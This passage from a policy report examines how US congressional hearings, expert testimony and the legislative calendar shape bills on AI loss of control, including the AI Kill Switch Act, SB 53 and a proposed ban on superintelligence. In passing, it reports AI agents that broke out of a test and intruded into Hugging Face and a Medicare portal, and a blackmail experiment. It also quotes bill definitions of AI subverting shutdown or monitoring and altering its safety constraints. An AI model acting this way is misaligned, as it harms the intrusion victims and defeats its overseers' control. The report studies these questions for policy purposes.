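A few researchers have looked for effects outside the hearing room. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) tested whether hearings reduce improper payments, which agencies make to contractors and clients by mistake or against the rules. Hearings did reduce them, but only slightly relative to the size of the problem. A similar study of AI would need a reliable count of incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authority. Developers hold most of that information, and stricter questioning might raise the count simply by leading companies to report more.

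### A small count of AI witnesses

The table covers six widely reported hearings on AI between May 2023 and March 2026. It counts each appearance separately, so Sam Altman is counted twice. It groups witnesses by employer, so the head of a trade association counts as industry.

| Hearing | Industry | Universities | Think tanks and advocacy groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, 16 May 2023 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
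| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, 25 July 2023 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Senate Commerce, 8 May 2025 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 25 June 2025 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| House Oversight subcommittee, 17 September 2025 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Senate Commerce subcommittee, 3 March 2026 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **12** | **3** | **5** |

Industry witnesses made 60% of these appearances, while business witnesses made 17% of those in the records of Ban and colleagues. Only four of the 12 industry witnesses came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and no serving federal official testified. These six prominent hearings are not a fair sample of Congress, because hearings with famous executives attract the most attention. Adding Hawley's hearing of September 2026 would change the mix of witnesses, since it included three people from AI research groups and a law professor.

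Witnesses raised loss of control at at least three of the six hearings. An exact count would require complete transcripts and a rule for which wording qualifies. A simple word search would miscount. At the first hearing, for example, a search for "control" would find Gary Marcus, who was talking mainly about unreliable chatbots, and miss Altman's proposal to test whether models can copy themselves and escape.

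### Which science each party cites

Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, matched policy documents to the scientific papers they cite. Their sample included 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing documents and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning.

Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite it as right-leaning ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science 196 more times on average in the next two-year Congress. This is stronger evidence than the overall comparison of committees because it follows the same committee over time.

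The parties also cited different papers. Only 5 to 6% of the cited papers appeared in documents from both sides, partly because a paper cited in only one document cannot appear on both. Allowing for this, Furnas and colleagues estimated that the overlap would be 12 to 13% if party made no difference. Among papers that congressional documents cited at least twice, the overlap was 31%, against an expected 59%.

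Different priorities explain part of this, but the gap remained when both sides wrote about the same topic. The Urban Institute, on the left, and the Employment Policies Institute, on the right, each published a document on the minimum wage. The first cited research on how the policy distributes income, and the second cited research on jobs. Only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both documents. Each could quote its sources accurately and still give readers only part of the evidence.

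In a follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) examined the papers that both parties cited. These made up 6.7% of nearly 200,000 papers, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in politics united in science*.

These figures don't show that Democrats learn more from science. Hearing documents include witnesses' written statements, so witnesses rather than members may have made many of the citations. Politicians can also cite studies that nobody in their office has read. The researchers checked whether Republicans made up the difference by relying more on witnesses from outside research, and their preliminary finding was that they did not.

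The party gap may be smaller on loss of control, or take a different form. Republicans such as Hawley and John Kennedy have been among the senators most worried about it, and Ted Lieu's kill-switch bill has support from both parties. Citation counts would also leave out much of the evidence, because research on loss of control often appears first as a preprint, before peer review, or on a developer's website, as Anthropic's did. Fewer than 2% of the papers that only one party's committees cited were preprints.

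Of these findings, the selective use of evidence probably applies best to AI. A supporter of strict rules can cite the experiments on deception, an opponent can cite the weak results on self-replication, and both can be accurate. A legislator who reads only one side's evidence won't know how mixed the evidence is.

### Experiments on legislators

Hearing records can't easily show whether information changes a legislator's mind, because legislators choose what to listen to. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, avoided this problem by working as an intern for the veterans' caucus of an unnamed state legislature. Over about a month, he briefed 76 legislators one at a time on bills he selected at random. He could then compare how often they co-sponsored bills he had briefed them on and bills he had not.

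Briefings increased co-sponsorship by 60%, a large relative effect on a low starting point. If legislators would otherwise have co-sponsored 5% of the bills, for example, a 60% increase would bring them to 8%. The best evidence that legislators paid attention to the content comes from a bill with a drafting error, which Zelizer criticized in his briefings. Legislators who heard about the error were less likely to co-sponsor the bill or vote for it, whereas a friendly visit alone should have increased support. This result is more tentative than the main one because it comes from a single bill.

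The briefings mainly persuaded legislators who already leaned toward supporting a bill. Those who were unlikely to support it stayed unconvinced, so better information left the legislature more polarized. The published article, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (2018), reports the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

Zelizer also studied legislators who had no briefing themselves but shared an office with someone who did, and concluded that "changing the mind of one person can lead others to follow" (Zelizer 2019, *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*). In combined data from this experiment and a repeat the next year, the effect on officemates was nearly 80% as large as the effect of a direct briefing. The officemate effect appeared for bills that reached the floor but not for bills that died in committee, which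 suggests that legislators ask a colleague when they are about to have to vote.

The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) describes a similar pattern in Congress, found by Christian Fong. When members moved to a new committee in the middle of a term, the colleagues they usually worked with began to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects. Briefing a few members whom others trust on AI may therefore be more effective than briefing a roomful of senators. But mistakes can spread the same way. If colleagues relied on Mark Warner's statement that Mythos broke into almost all classified systems, they would also have picked up any error in it.

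In a third experiment, a bipartisan caucus of new legislators chose bills at random for extra discussion. Discussion increased support, especially among legislators who weren't in the sponsor's party. Before the discussions, legislators had been less willing to support a bill from the other party, even when its sponsor's general views were close to their own. Group discussion nearly eliminated that reluctance. These results contrast with those of the one-on-one briefings, but they are less precise because the caucus randomized bills rather than legislators. They offer some support for sessions that mix the parties, such as the Insight Forums, but less for Bernie Sanders's briefing in September 2026, which only one Republican attended.

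### Who delivers the message

*Limits of Lobbying* reports four more experiments, run in two states between 2016 and 2018. A nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a passionate member of the public or professional lobbyists did. The experiments took place in different legislative sessions, so differences between the bills may explain part of the gap. Even so, the result supports giving legislatures their own advisers on AI rather than relying on developers and campaigners to explain it.

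Those advisers have to compete for legislators' time with people who have other advantages. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman ran a randomized experiment in which a political organization tried to arrange meetings between 191 congressional offices and its local members who had donated to campaigns. They concluded that donations help people get access. Access matters because legislators can't learn from someone who never gets a meeting, though the experiment doesn't show that donors get the policies they want.

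The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a much larger trial that resembles the AI problem more closely because it took place while the science was still changing. Researchers assigned 3,034 state legislators on health committees to receive emails connecting them with scientists and short briefs about COVID-19, and another 1,016 to a control group. The trial measured how legislators used the language of COVID-19 research on social media between April 2020 and March 2021. Such language is easier to count than learning but a poor substitute for it, since an aide can post about a study without changing the legislator's vote.

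### Surveys

Furnas and colleagues also surveyed roughly 3,500 people who work in or around politics, including congressional staff, officials, lobbyists, political journalists and company executives. Among Democrats, 96% at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, and 44% trusted them completely. Among Republicans, the figures were 64% and 10%. Respondents in both parties trusted scientists more than their party's voters did.

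The survey also asked about the National Academies, the country's best-known body of scientific advisers. About 61% of the Democrats and 23% of the Republicans called it very trustworthy on public policy. Even a nonpartisan expert report on loss of control might therefore persuade Democrats much more than Republicans. But the survey asked about scientists in general. A Republican aide who distrusts university climate researchers may think differently about an engineer at OpenAI, and a Democratic aide may trust a university professor but not the engineer.

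Surveys about AI need careful wording. If a questionnaire asks staff whether they worry about "AI risk", someone who fears deepfakes gives the same answer as someone who fears losing control of a model. A better question would describe one event, such as a model that its developer can't shut down, and give a time period. Andrew Garbarino's remark that 95% of his colleagues did not understand what was going on with AI was one chairman's impression, not survey evidence, though he was in a good position to form one.

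### From veterans' bills to loss of control

The findings about who gets heard probably apply fairly well to hearings on AI, because chairs choose witnesses on AI under the same rules as any others and have the same partisan reasons to prefer some over others.

The findings about persuasion are harder to apply to AI. Zelizer worked in a legislature with no veterans' committee, and none of the 737 groups with registered lobbyists represented veterans. His briefings may have been the only research many legislators saw on those bills. AI companies and their critics lobby heavily, so one more briefing would probably matter less. But few members know much about frontier models, so they have more to learn.

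Zelizer thinks his briefings increased support because they reduced uncertainty. An honest briefing on loss of control might increase it. A senator who has heard only confident warnings, or only confident dismissals, could come away from the review by Uuk and colleagues less sure. She would have learned something, but a study that measured only co-sponsorship would record no effect, or even a negative one.

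Legislators also learn whom to trust by seeing who turns out to be right. If an adviser says that a veterans' benefit will cost $10 million and it costs $50 million, legislators will be more careful with that adviser's next estimate. Nobody has a record like that on permanent loss of control, because it has not happened. Members can still check shorter-term forecasts, such as Clark's about when "powerful AI" would arrive. A witness who is right about how fast models improve may know the technology well, but could still be wrong about whether people can control it.

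A state legislature could repeat Zelizer's experiment with AI bills. It could offer briefings on a random selection of them and ask legislators factual questions before and after, such as whether a bill would cover a model that the developer never releases. It could also ask how likely they think loss of control is, to see whether the briefing changed their opinions too. Asking both kinds of questions would distinguish learning from persuasion, which a count of co-sponsors can't do.

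## Tracing testimony into bills

Zelizer could measure the effect of his briefings because he chose the bills at random. Nobody can do that with a bill already before Congress, so anyone who wants to know whether a witness influenced it has to compare dates, texts and the reasons its sponsors give.

### A test of influence

It is reasonable to say that testimony influenced a bill if four things are true:

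1. A witness put forward the idea before the sponsor did.
2. The sponsor heard the testimony or cites it.
3. The bill's text matches what the witness proposed, and not just the general subject.
4. No incident, lobbying campaign or election explains the timing better.

A bill can meet the first three conditions by coincidence, because the same few ideas about AI circulate among researchers, lobbyists and congressional staff. A lobbyist may have given the sponsor the idea months earlier and then suggested the witness. The fourth condition can be too strict, because an incident may determine when a sponsor introduces a bill even if its contents came from a witness. It helps to consider a bill's timing and content separately.

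### Licensing

Licensing is the best federal example of testimony's influence. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable models. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the session, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, questioned him and published a framework for an AI law less than four months later. Its first point is a licensing regime run by an independent body, according to the unofficial copy in a policy database, AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). To get a license, companies would have to test their models before release, manage risks and report incidents.

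The framework may have had sources other than Altman. Lindsey Graham was already pressing for a new agency at the same hearing. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that its director told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need an agency to license AI software. Altman had said licenses were for systems approaching AGI, but the framework gives GPT-4, which OpenAI had already released, as an example of a model that would need one. Several of the framework's other points, such as those on Section 230 and election interference, follow the senators' own questions. The framework doesn't mention loss of control, although Altman had proposed testing whether models could copy themselves and escape.

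The popularity of ChatGPT explains why senators wanted an AI law in 2023, but not why these two chose licensing. Testimony probably influenced that choice.

The week after publishing the framework with Hawley, Blumenthal told another hearing, "Make no mistake, there will be regulation" (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). He hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year (Inside Privacy, *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation*, 2023). He and Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate two years later, on 29 September 2025.

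The bill would require developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. They would have to hand over code, training data and the model on request. A developer that refused could not release the model and would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. But the bill doesn't require a model to pass any test, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release its model after receiving an alarming report.

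Licensing remains only in a list of subjects on which the energy secretary would have to send Congress recommendations within 360 days. By then Altman had also stopped campaigning for licensing, at least at his Senate appearance that May, but nothing shows that this is why the senators backed away from it.

The testing program resembles a proposal that Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network made to a House committee in June 2025, three months before the bill. Beall wanted a classified government program to measure the risk of losing control, and the bill would provide classified testing to estimate how likely loss-of-control incidents are. But Hawley and Blumenthal are senators and did not sit on that committee. If they got the idea from Beall, it may have come through his advocacy group. Hawley himself gave a more general explanation, saying that Congress must not let national security, civil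 liberties and labor protections take a back seat to AI, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress test data on which to base regulation. Its sponsors apparently thought lawmakers still lacked such data after two years of hearings.

Licensing returned in a different form in 2026 with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill would have the government license the organizations that audit developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Altman recommended independent auditors in 2023, but so many others have done so since that the bill is weak evidence of his influence.

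### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Their press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), said the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the attack and a June dispute over Anthropic's models. It also cited a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. It did not mention any hearing.

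However, the draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, before the public knew about the attack. The attack drew attention to the bill and may have affected when the sponsors introduced it, but it can't be the reason they wrote it. Mark Warner's plan to have the National Security Agency test the most powerful models before release also came before OpenAI's disclosure, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Afterwards he said the incident was "precisely why" the country needed such testing.

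The wording of the Kill Switch Act also suggests that its drafters did not have the Hugging Face attack in mind. The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which an AI system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator", but excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke out, so the company could argue that the definition doesn't cover the attack. The government could reply that a test is no longer structured once the agents are inside another company's servers. A drafter responding to the attack would probably have settled this.

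The definition is wider than the usual meaning of loss of control because it includes cases where people can still stop the system. This makes sense in a law about off switches, since a shutdown order works only while the developer can still carry it out.

Much of the definition closely resembles the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill of the previous year.

| Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Kill Switch Act (2026) |
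|---|---|
| "alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization" | "altering operational rules or safety restrictions without the authorization" of the developer or operator |
| "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms" | "subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism" |
| "pursues goals that are different from those intended" by people | pursues a goal that the developer or operator did not intend |

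Both bills may have borrowed from a third text. Either way, the drafters seem to have relied more on existing legal language than on testimony.

The June dispute explains the rest of the bill better than the attack does. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to get Anthropic's two most powerful models taken offline. In a later article, *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) complained that the government had to "improvise with a blunt trade instrument" and had no option between doing nothing and a complete shutdown. His bill would provide such options by letting the homeland security secretary order a developer to cut off some users, suspend a model or shut it down, depending on how serious the incident was. A company that defied the order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The timing also fits, because the Commerce Department acted a month before the date on the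 draft.

Testimony may still have played a part. Moran heard Jack Clark describe Anthropic's blackmail experiment in June 2025, and he asked about AI systems that do their own research. Beall, who testified beside Clark, endorsed the bill in the press release. Only Moran and his staff can say whether he became worried at the hearing and then worked with Beall's group on a solution, or came to the subject some other way.

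### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders has openly relied on expert warnings. His March 2026 draft, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), begins its findings with warnings from "leading experts and industry leaders" about unchecked AI. On 3 September he and Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had safety rules in place. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

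The announcement came five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and almost two weeks before Geoffrey Hinton spoke at Sanders's private briefing, so neither event can have prompted it. The Hugging Face attack is a more likely influence, because Casar had spent August questioning OpenAI about it. Sanders pointed to the news in his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, saying there was a frightening new story about Big Tech "nearly every day".

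Sanders had also heard David Krueger and others at a panel on the control problem in April. But he hosted that panel himself and had drafted the moratorium the month before. The panel may have given him better arguments for a position he already held.

Sanders and Casar's bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks. The same phrase appears in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which would only test for superintelligence and suggest ways to manage it. The summary's definition also includes systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

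Sanders and Casar had introduced the bill in both chambers by mid-November, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a guide from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The guide lists more specific criteria, including whether a system can speed up AI research and whether it can keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Witnesses had raised both concerns. These criteria would make the ban more practical to enforce because they are easier to test than whether a system could disempower humanity.

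### Bills that came before the witness

A hearing can support a bill that legislators have already decided to write. When the law professor Paul Ohm recommended liability for AI cyberattacks to Hawley's subcommittee in September 2026, Hawley and Chris Murphy were already planning a liability bill, which became the AI Agent Accountability Act. Ohm may have improved the bill or made it easier to defend, but he was not the only source of the idea.

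An election can also explain a change that looks like the result of testimony. In November Trahan began to rewrite the FRONTIER Act. The new version would make developers disclose their work on recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it, according to Lau and colleagues. Beall had warned a House committee about recursive self-improvement 17 months earlier, as had other witnesses since. But Trahan released an outline of the changes on 19 November, 16 days after her party won both chambers. The election gave her the chance to add these requirements, which testimony may have suggested.

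### The Senate talks of September 2026

The talks involved Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported on 11 September that they were discussing a "duty of care", which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Four days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors.

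Cruz said he wanted to "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which are mainly risks of misuse. Klobuchar spoke more broadly of testing models to make sure AI is safe. The senators could therefore have agreed on a bill while disagreeing about whether it should cover loss of control.

The test of influence is of little use for these talks, because the senators published no text and reporters relied on aides and lobbyists. Companies were trying to shape the result. OpenAI was the most supportive of the proposal, while Anthropic, some Democrats and AI safety groups feared it would let the industry regulate itself (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). Meanwhile, Hawley and Blumenthal urged congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

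By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

### SB 1047 and SB 53 in California

California offers a clearer example of expert advice changing a law. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator, proposed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Ars Technica's *Outcry from big AI firms over California AI kill switch bill* (2024) described protests from the industry, including over the requirement that developers be able to turn a model off. Among prominent scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell supported the bill, while Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li opposed it, partly because they thought it would hurt open-source developers. Both sides made much of their case in letters and articles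 rather than at hearings.

The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it regulated models by size and cost, even though smaller models could be just as dangerous in some uses. He also wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He appointed the working group on frontier models, with Li as one of its leaders.

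Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in early 2025 mainly as a measure to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In July, a few weeks after the working group published its final report, he added requirements for transparency and incident reporting, and said he was following the group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) |
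|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required, with a redacted copy made public | Required only of the largest developers, who must publish it |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

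SB 53 largely passes the test. The group made its recommendations first, Wiener cited them, the law's opening findings credit the group, and most of the law's text matches the recommendations. The main rival explanation is that the veto had shown Wiener he needed a milder bill. The veto probably explains why he dropped the strictest duties, and the report helps explain what replaced them. He did not adopt the group's recommendation for outside testing.

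SB 53 still applies only to developers of very large models, so it does little to address Newsom's main written objection to SB 1047. He may have cared more about the duties SB 1047 imposed than about its size threshold. SB 53 dropped the off-switch requirement, which was the provision that dealt most directly with loss of control. It does require developers to report cases in which loss of control of a model causes death or injury, but those reports come after the harm has occurred.

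Lieu, who represents part of Los Angeles County, proposed a federal off switch two years after California's legislature passed one, which is another reason to doubt that the idea came from a congressional witness. Wiener won a House seat in November 2026. Crowell & Moring write that he wants federal safety requirements with independent verification, so he may revive more of SB 1047 in the House.

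### What Congress has not acted on

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a binding statute on how developers build, test or release frontier models. In July, Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that AI remained subject to state laws and general-purpose statutes. Those laws can still be powerful, as the order against Anthropic shows. Lieu said in August that his bill needed to pass before the end of the year because AI models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In mid-November, Crowell & Moring still listed Lieu's bill, the FRONTIER Act and the superintelligence ban as proposals for the next Congress.

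Congress has thus heard many specific requests, from Altman's self-replication tests to Daniel Kokotajlo's disclosure of incident logs, without making any of them law.

### The reasons lawmakers give

Lawmakers often mention competition with China. Thune told reporters that Congress could set guardrails "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race". His argument is more about how to write a law than whether to have one. Moran told the House hearing in June 2025 that the United States had to win the race, and he still sponsored the Kill Switch Act a year later.

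President Trump made the argument about innovation bluntly on 14 September, when he wrote that AI executives were asking for rules that could drive their own industry into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster growth. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also leaves out what a loss of control would cost.

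Some politicians doubt the risk itself. Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and said that existing powers were adequate. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, but he did not call the risk a hoax, so more evidence could still persuade him. Trump is a bigger obstacle because he can veto a bill. Even after their victory, Democrats will need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto if everyone votes.

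The dispute over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, has less to do with the danger. Many Republicans and companies want one national standard, while many Democrats and state legislators don't want to give up stronger state rules for a weak federal standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would allow state laws that are more protective, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of November, according to Lau and colleagues. The two sponsors already agree that frontier models need outside scrutiny, so more expert testimony on loss of control would probably not settle their disagreement.

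The Trump administration has also opposed state bills directly. In February 2026 it wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Republican Doug Fiefia that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary, so he may be able to try again from the Senate.

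## Why Congress falls behind models in development

Congress falls behind the newest frontier models for three reasons. Models improve while members deliberate, developers disclose incidents long after they happen, and elections and recesses leave few days for passing laws. A law that shortens one of these delays may not shorten the other two.

### How far models move in a year

A model's time horizon, as METR defines it, is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts. Samuel Hammond cited METR's estimates to the House in September 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, more than 270 times as long.

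These figures are rough. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so nobody knows how far Mythos is from that mark. METR also revises its estimates. Its figure for GPT-5 was two hours and 17 minutes when Hammond testified and three hours and 34 minutes in the January 2026 table. A correction in March then cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A time horizon measures skill, not disobedience, so a model with a long one isn't necessarily hard to control.

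For Congress, the trend matters more than any single figure. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/*d*).

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) both estimated a doubling time of about four months, which gives an eightfold increase in a year. METR's January table implied a doubling every 89 days since 2024, which would give a 17-fold increase in a year. The slower pace of 2019 to 2025, a doubling about every seven months, would give a little over a threefold increase.

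In a hypothetical case, a committee holds a hearing in January on agents that can do one day's work without help, and the president signs the resulting bill a year later. If the amount of work agents can do without help doubles every four months, they can do eight days' work by the time the bill is signed. If the bill takes a full two-year Congress, they can do 64 days' work.

Some laws stay useful longer than others when models change this quickly. A requirement to be able to switch a model off makes sense however capable the model is, but a safety test designed for one-day tasks may miss what an agent does on the fifth day of a longer task.

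### How late legislators hear of incidents

The table counts days from when OpenAI's agents got in. The dates of the Hugging Face attack and its discovery come from OpenAI's own technical report.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get in | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI finds out | 20 July (day 9) | By 12 August (day 55) |
| Public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July (day 10) | 23 September at the earliest (day 97) |
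| First hearing on it | 30 September (day 81) | 6 October (day 110) |
| From disclosure to hearing | 71 days | 13 days at most |

Hawley's session on 30 September appears to be the first by a congressional committee devoted to the Hugging Face attack, although Jay Obernolte had raised the attack with the president's science adviser the week it was disclosed. The length of the delay also depends on when the incident began. Agents first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May, 56 days before the public disclosure and 127 days before the Senate session.

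The delays came at different stages in the two cases. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, and Congress then took ten weeks to hold a hearing. In the Medicare case, the company and the Australian government accounted for more than three months of the delay, and the parliament for less than two weeks. A rule requiring faster reporting would therefore have helped the Australians much more than the Americans.

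Hugging Face also detected the break-in on its own and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. If the victim misses an intrusion, as Medicare did, the delay is the time the developer takes to find it plus the time the developer chooses to wait before disclosing it.

### The calendar

Congress returned from its summer recess on 14 September 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The House had four legislative days left before the election on 3 November. No committee can write, debate and pass a careful law on a new subject in four days. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI, according to The Straits Times, but the House leadership didn't want one.

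On 29 September, Mark Warner asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill did not yet have a number. Unanimous consent skips committee review and a recorded vote, but a single senator can block it, and Ted Cruz did. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, wanted the Senate to take up the subject after the election, or sooner if AI caused a catastrophe.

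The change of majority adds further delay. Bills lapse if they have not passed when a Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors must introduce them again. The new chairs must also hire staff and set their agendas. The new Congress starts about 111 days after the September return. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, it nearly doubles in that period.

Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Under current rules, most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats will need at least four Republican votes before a bill can reach the president, who could still veto it.

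The calendar explains only part of the delay. On 29 October, The New York Times reported on Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Huang testified at a public Senate hearing 35 days later, with an election in between. Congress took twice as long to respond to Hugging Face. Lawmakers could also attach their proposals on chips to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

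Congress has also moved slowly when no election explained the delay. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group formed by Chuck Schumer recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards. Congress has done little about it, as the Associated Press noted. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, told reporters in November 2026, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything" (WFTV).

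### Models that only their developers have seen

Unreleased models are the hardest for Congress to follow because the developer may be the only one who knows they exist. Once a company releases a model, researchers can test it and members of Congress can try it. Before then, outsiders see only what the company decides to show them. Even METR's investigators could not query the internal model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

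The federal government has a program that might give Congress an independent view of models in development. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access up to 30 days before release. Hickok (2026) objects in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. Because the test concerns hacking, a model could also complete the process without anyone checking whether it obeys an order to stop.

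An official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished the framework for these reviews but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News reported in September that the companies don't have to publish the results or even say whether they took part. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive", but Congress has no way to tell what that means.

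In June, administration officials told CAISI, the government's existing AI-testing unit, to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally, so the government continued to learn about them but told the public less.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August: Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly. They asked it to provide, within 30 days, an unclassified account of its policy on limiting access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary (MeriTalk). The government had recently forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and the senators worried mainly that American companies would lose customers to Chinese competitors if their models could disappear without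 explanation. They also wanted Congress to put the review process into law.

On 6 October two Democratic senators sent another letter, this time about the industry's influence on the framework, which Gold described as still unreleased.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal offices on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) presents the group's argument that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their products, with no oversight from Congress. That claim goes further than the order, which calls the reviews voluntary, but a developer that has just seen the government cut off Anthropic's users might not feel free to refuse.

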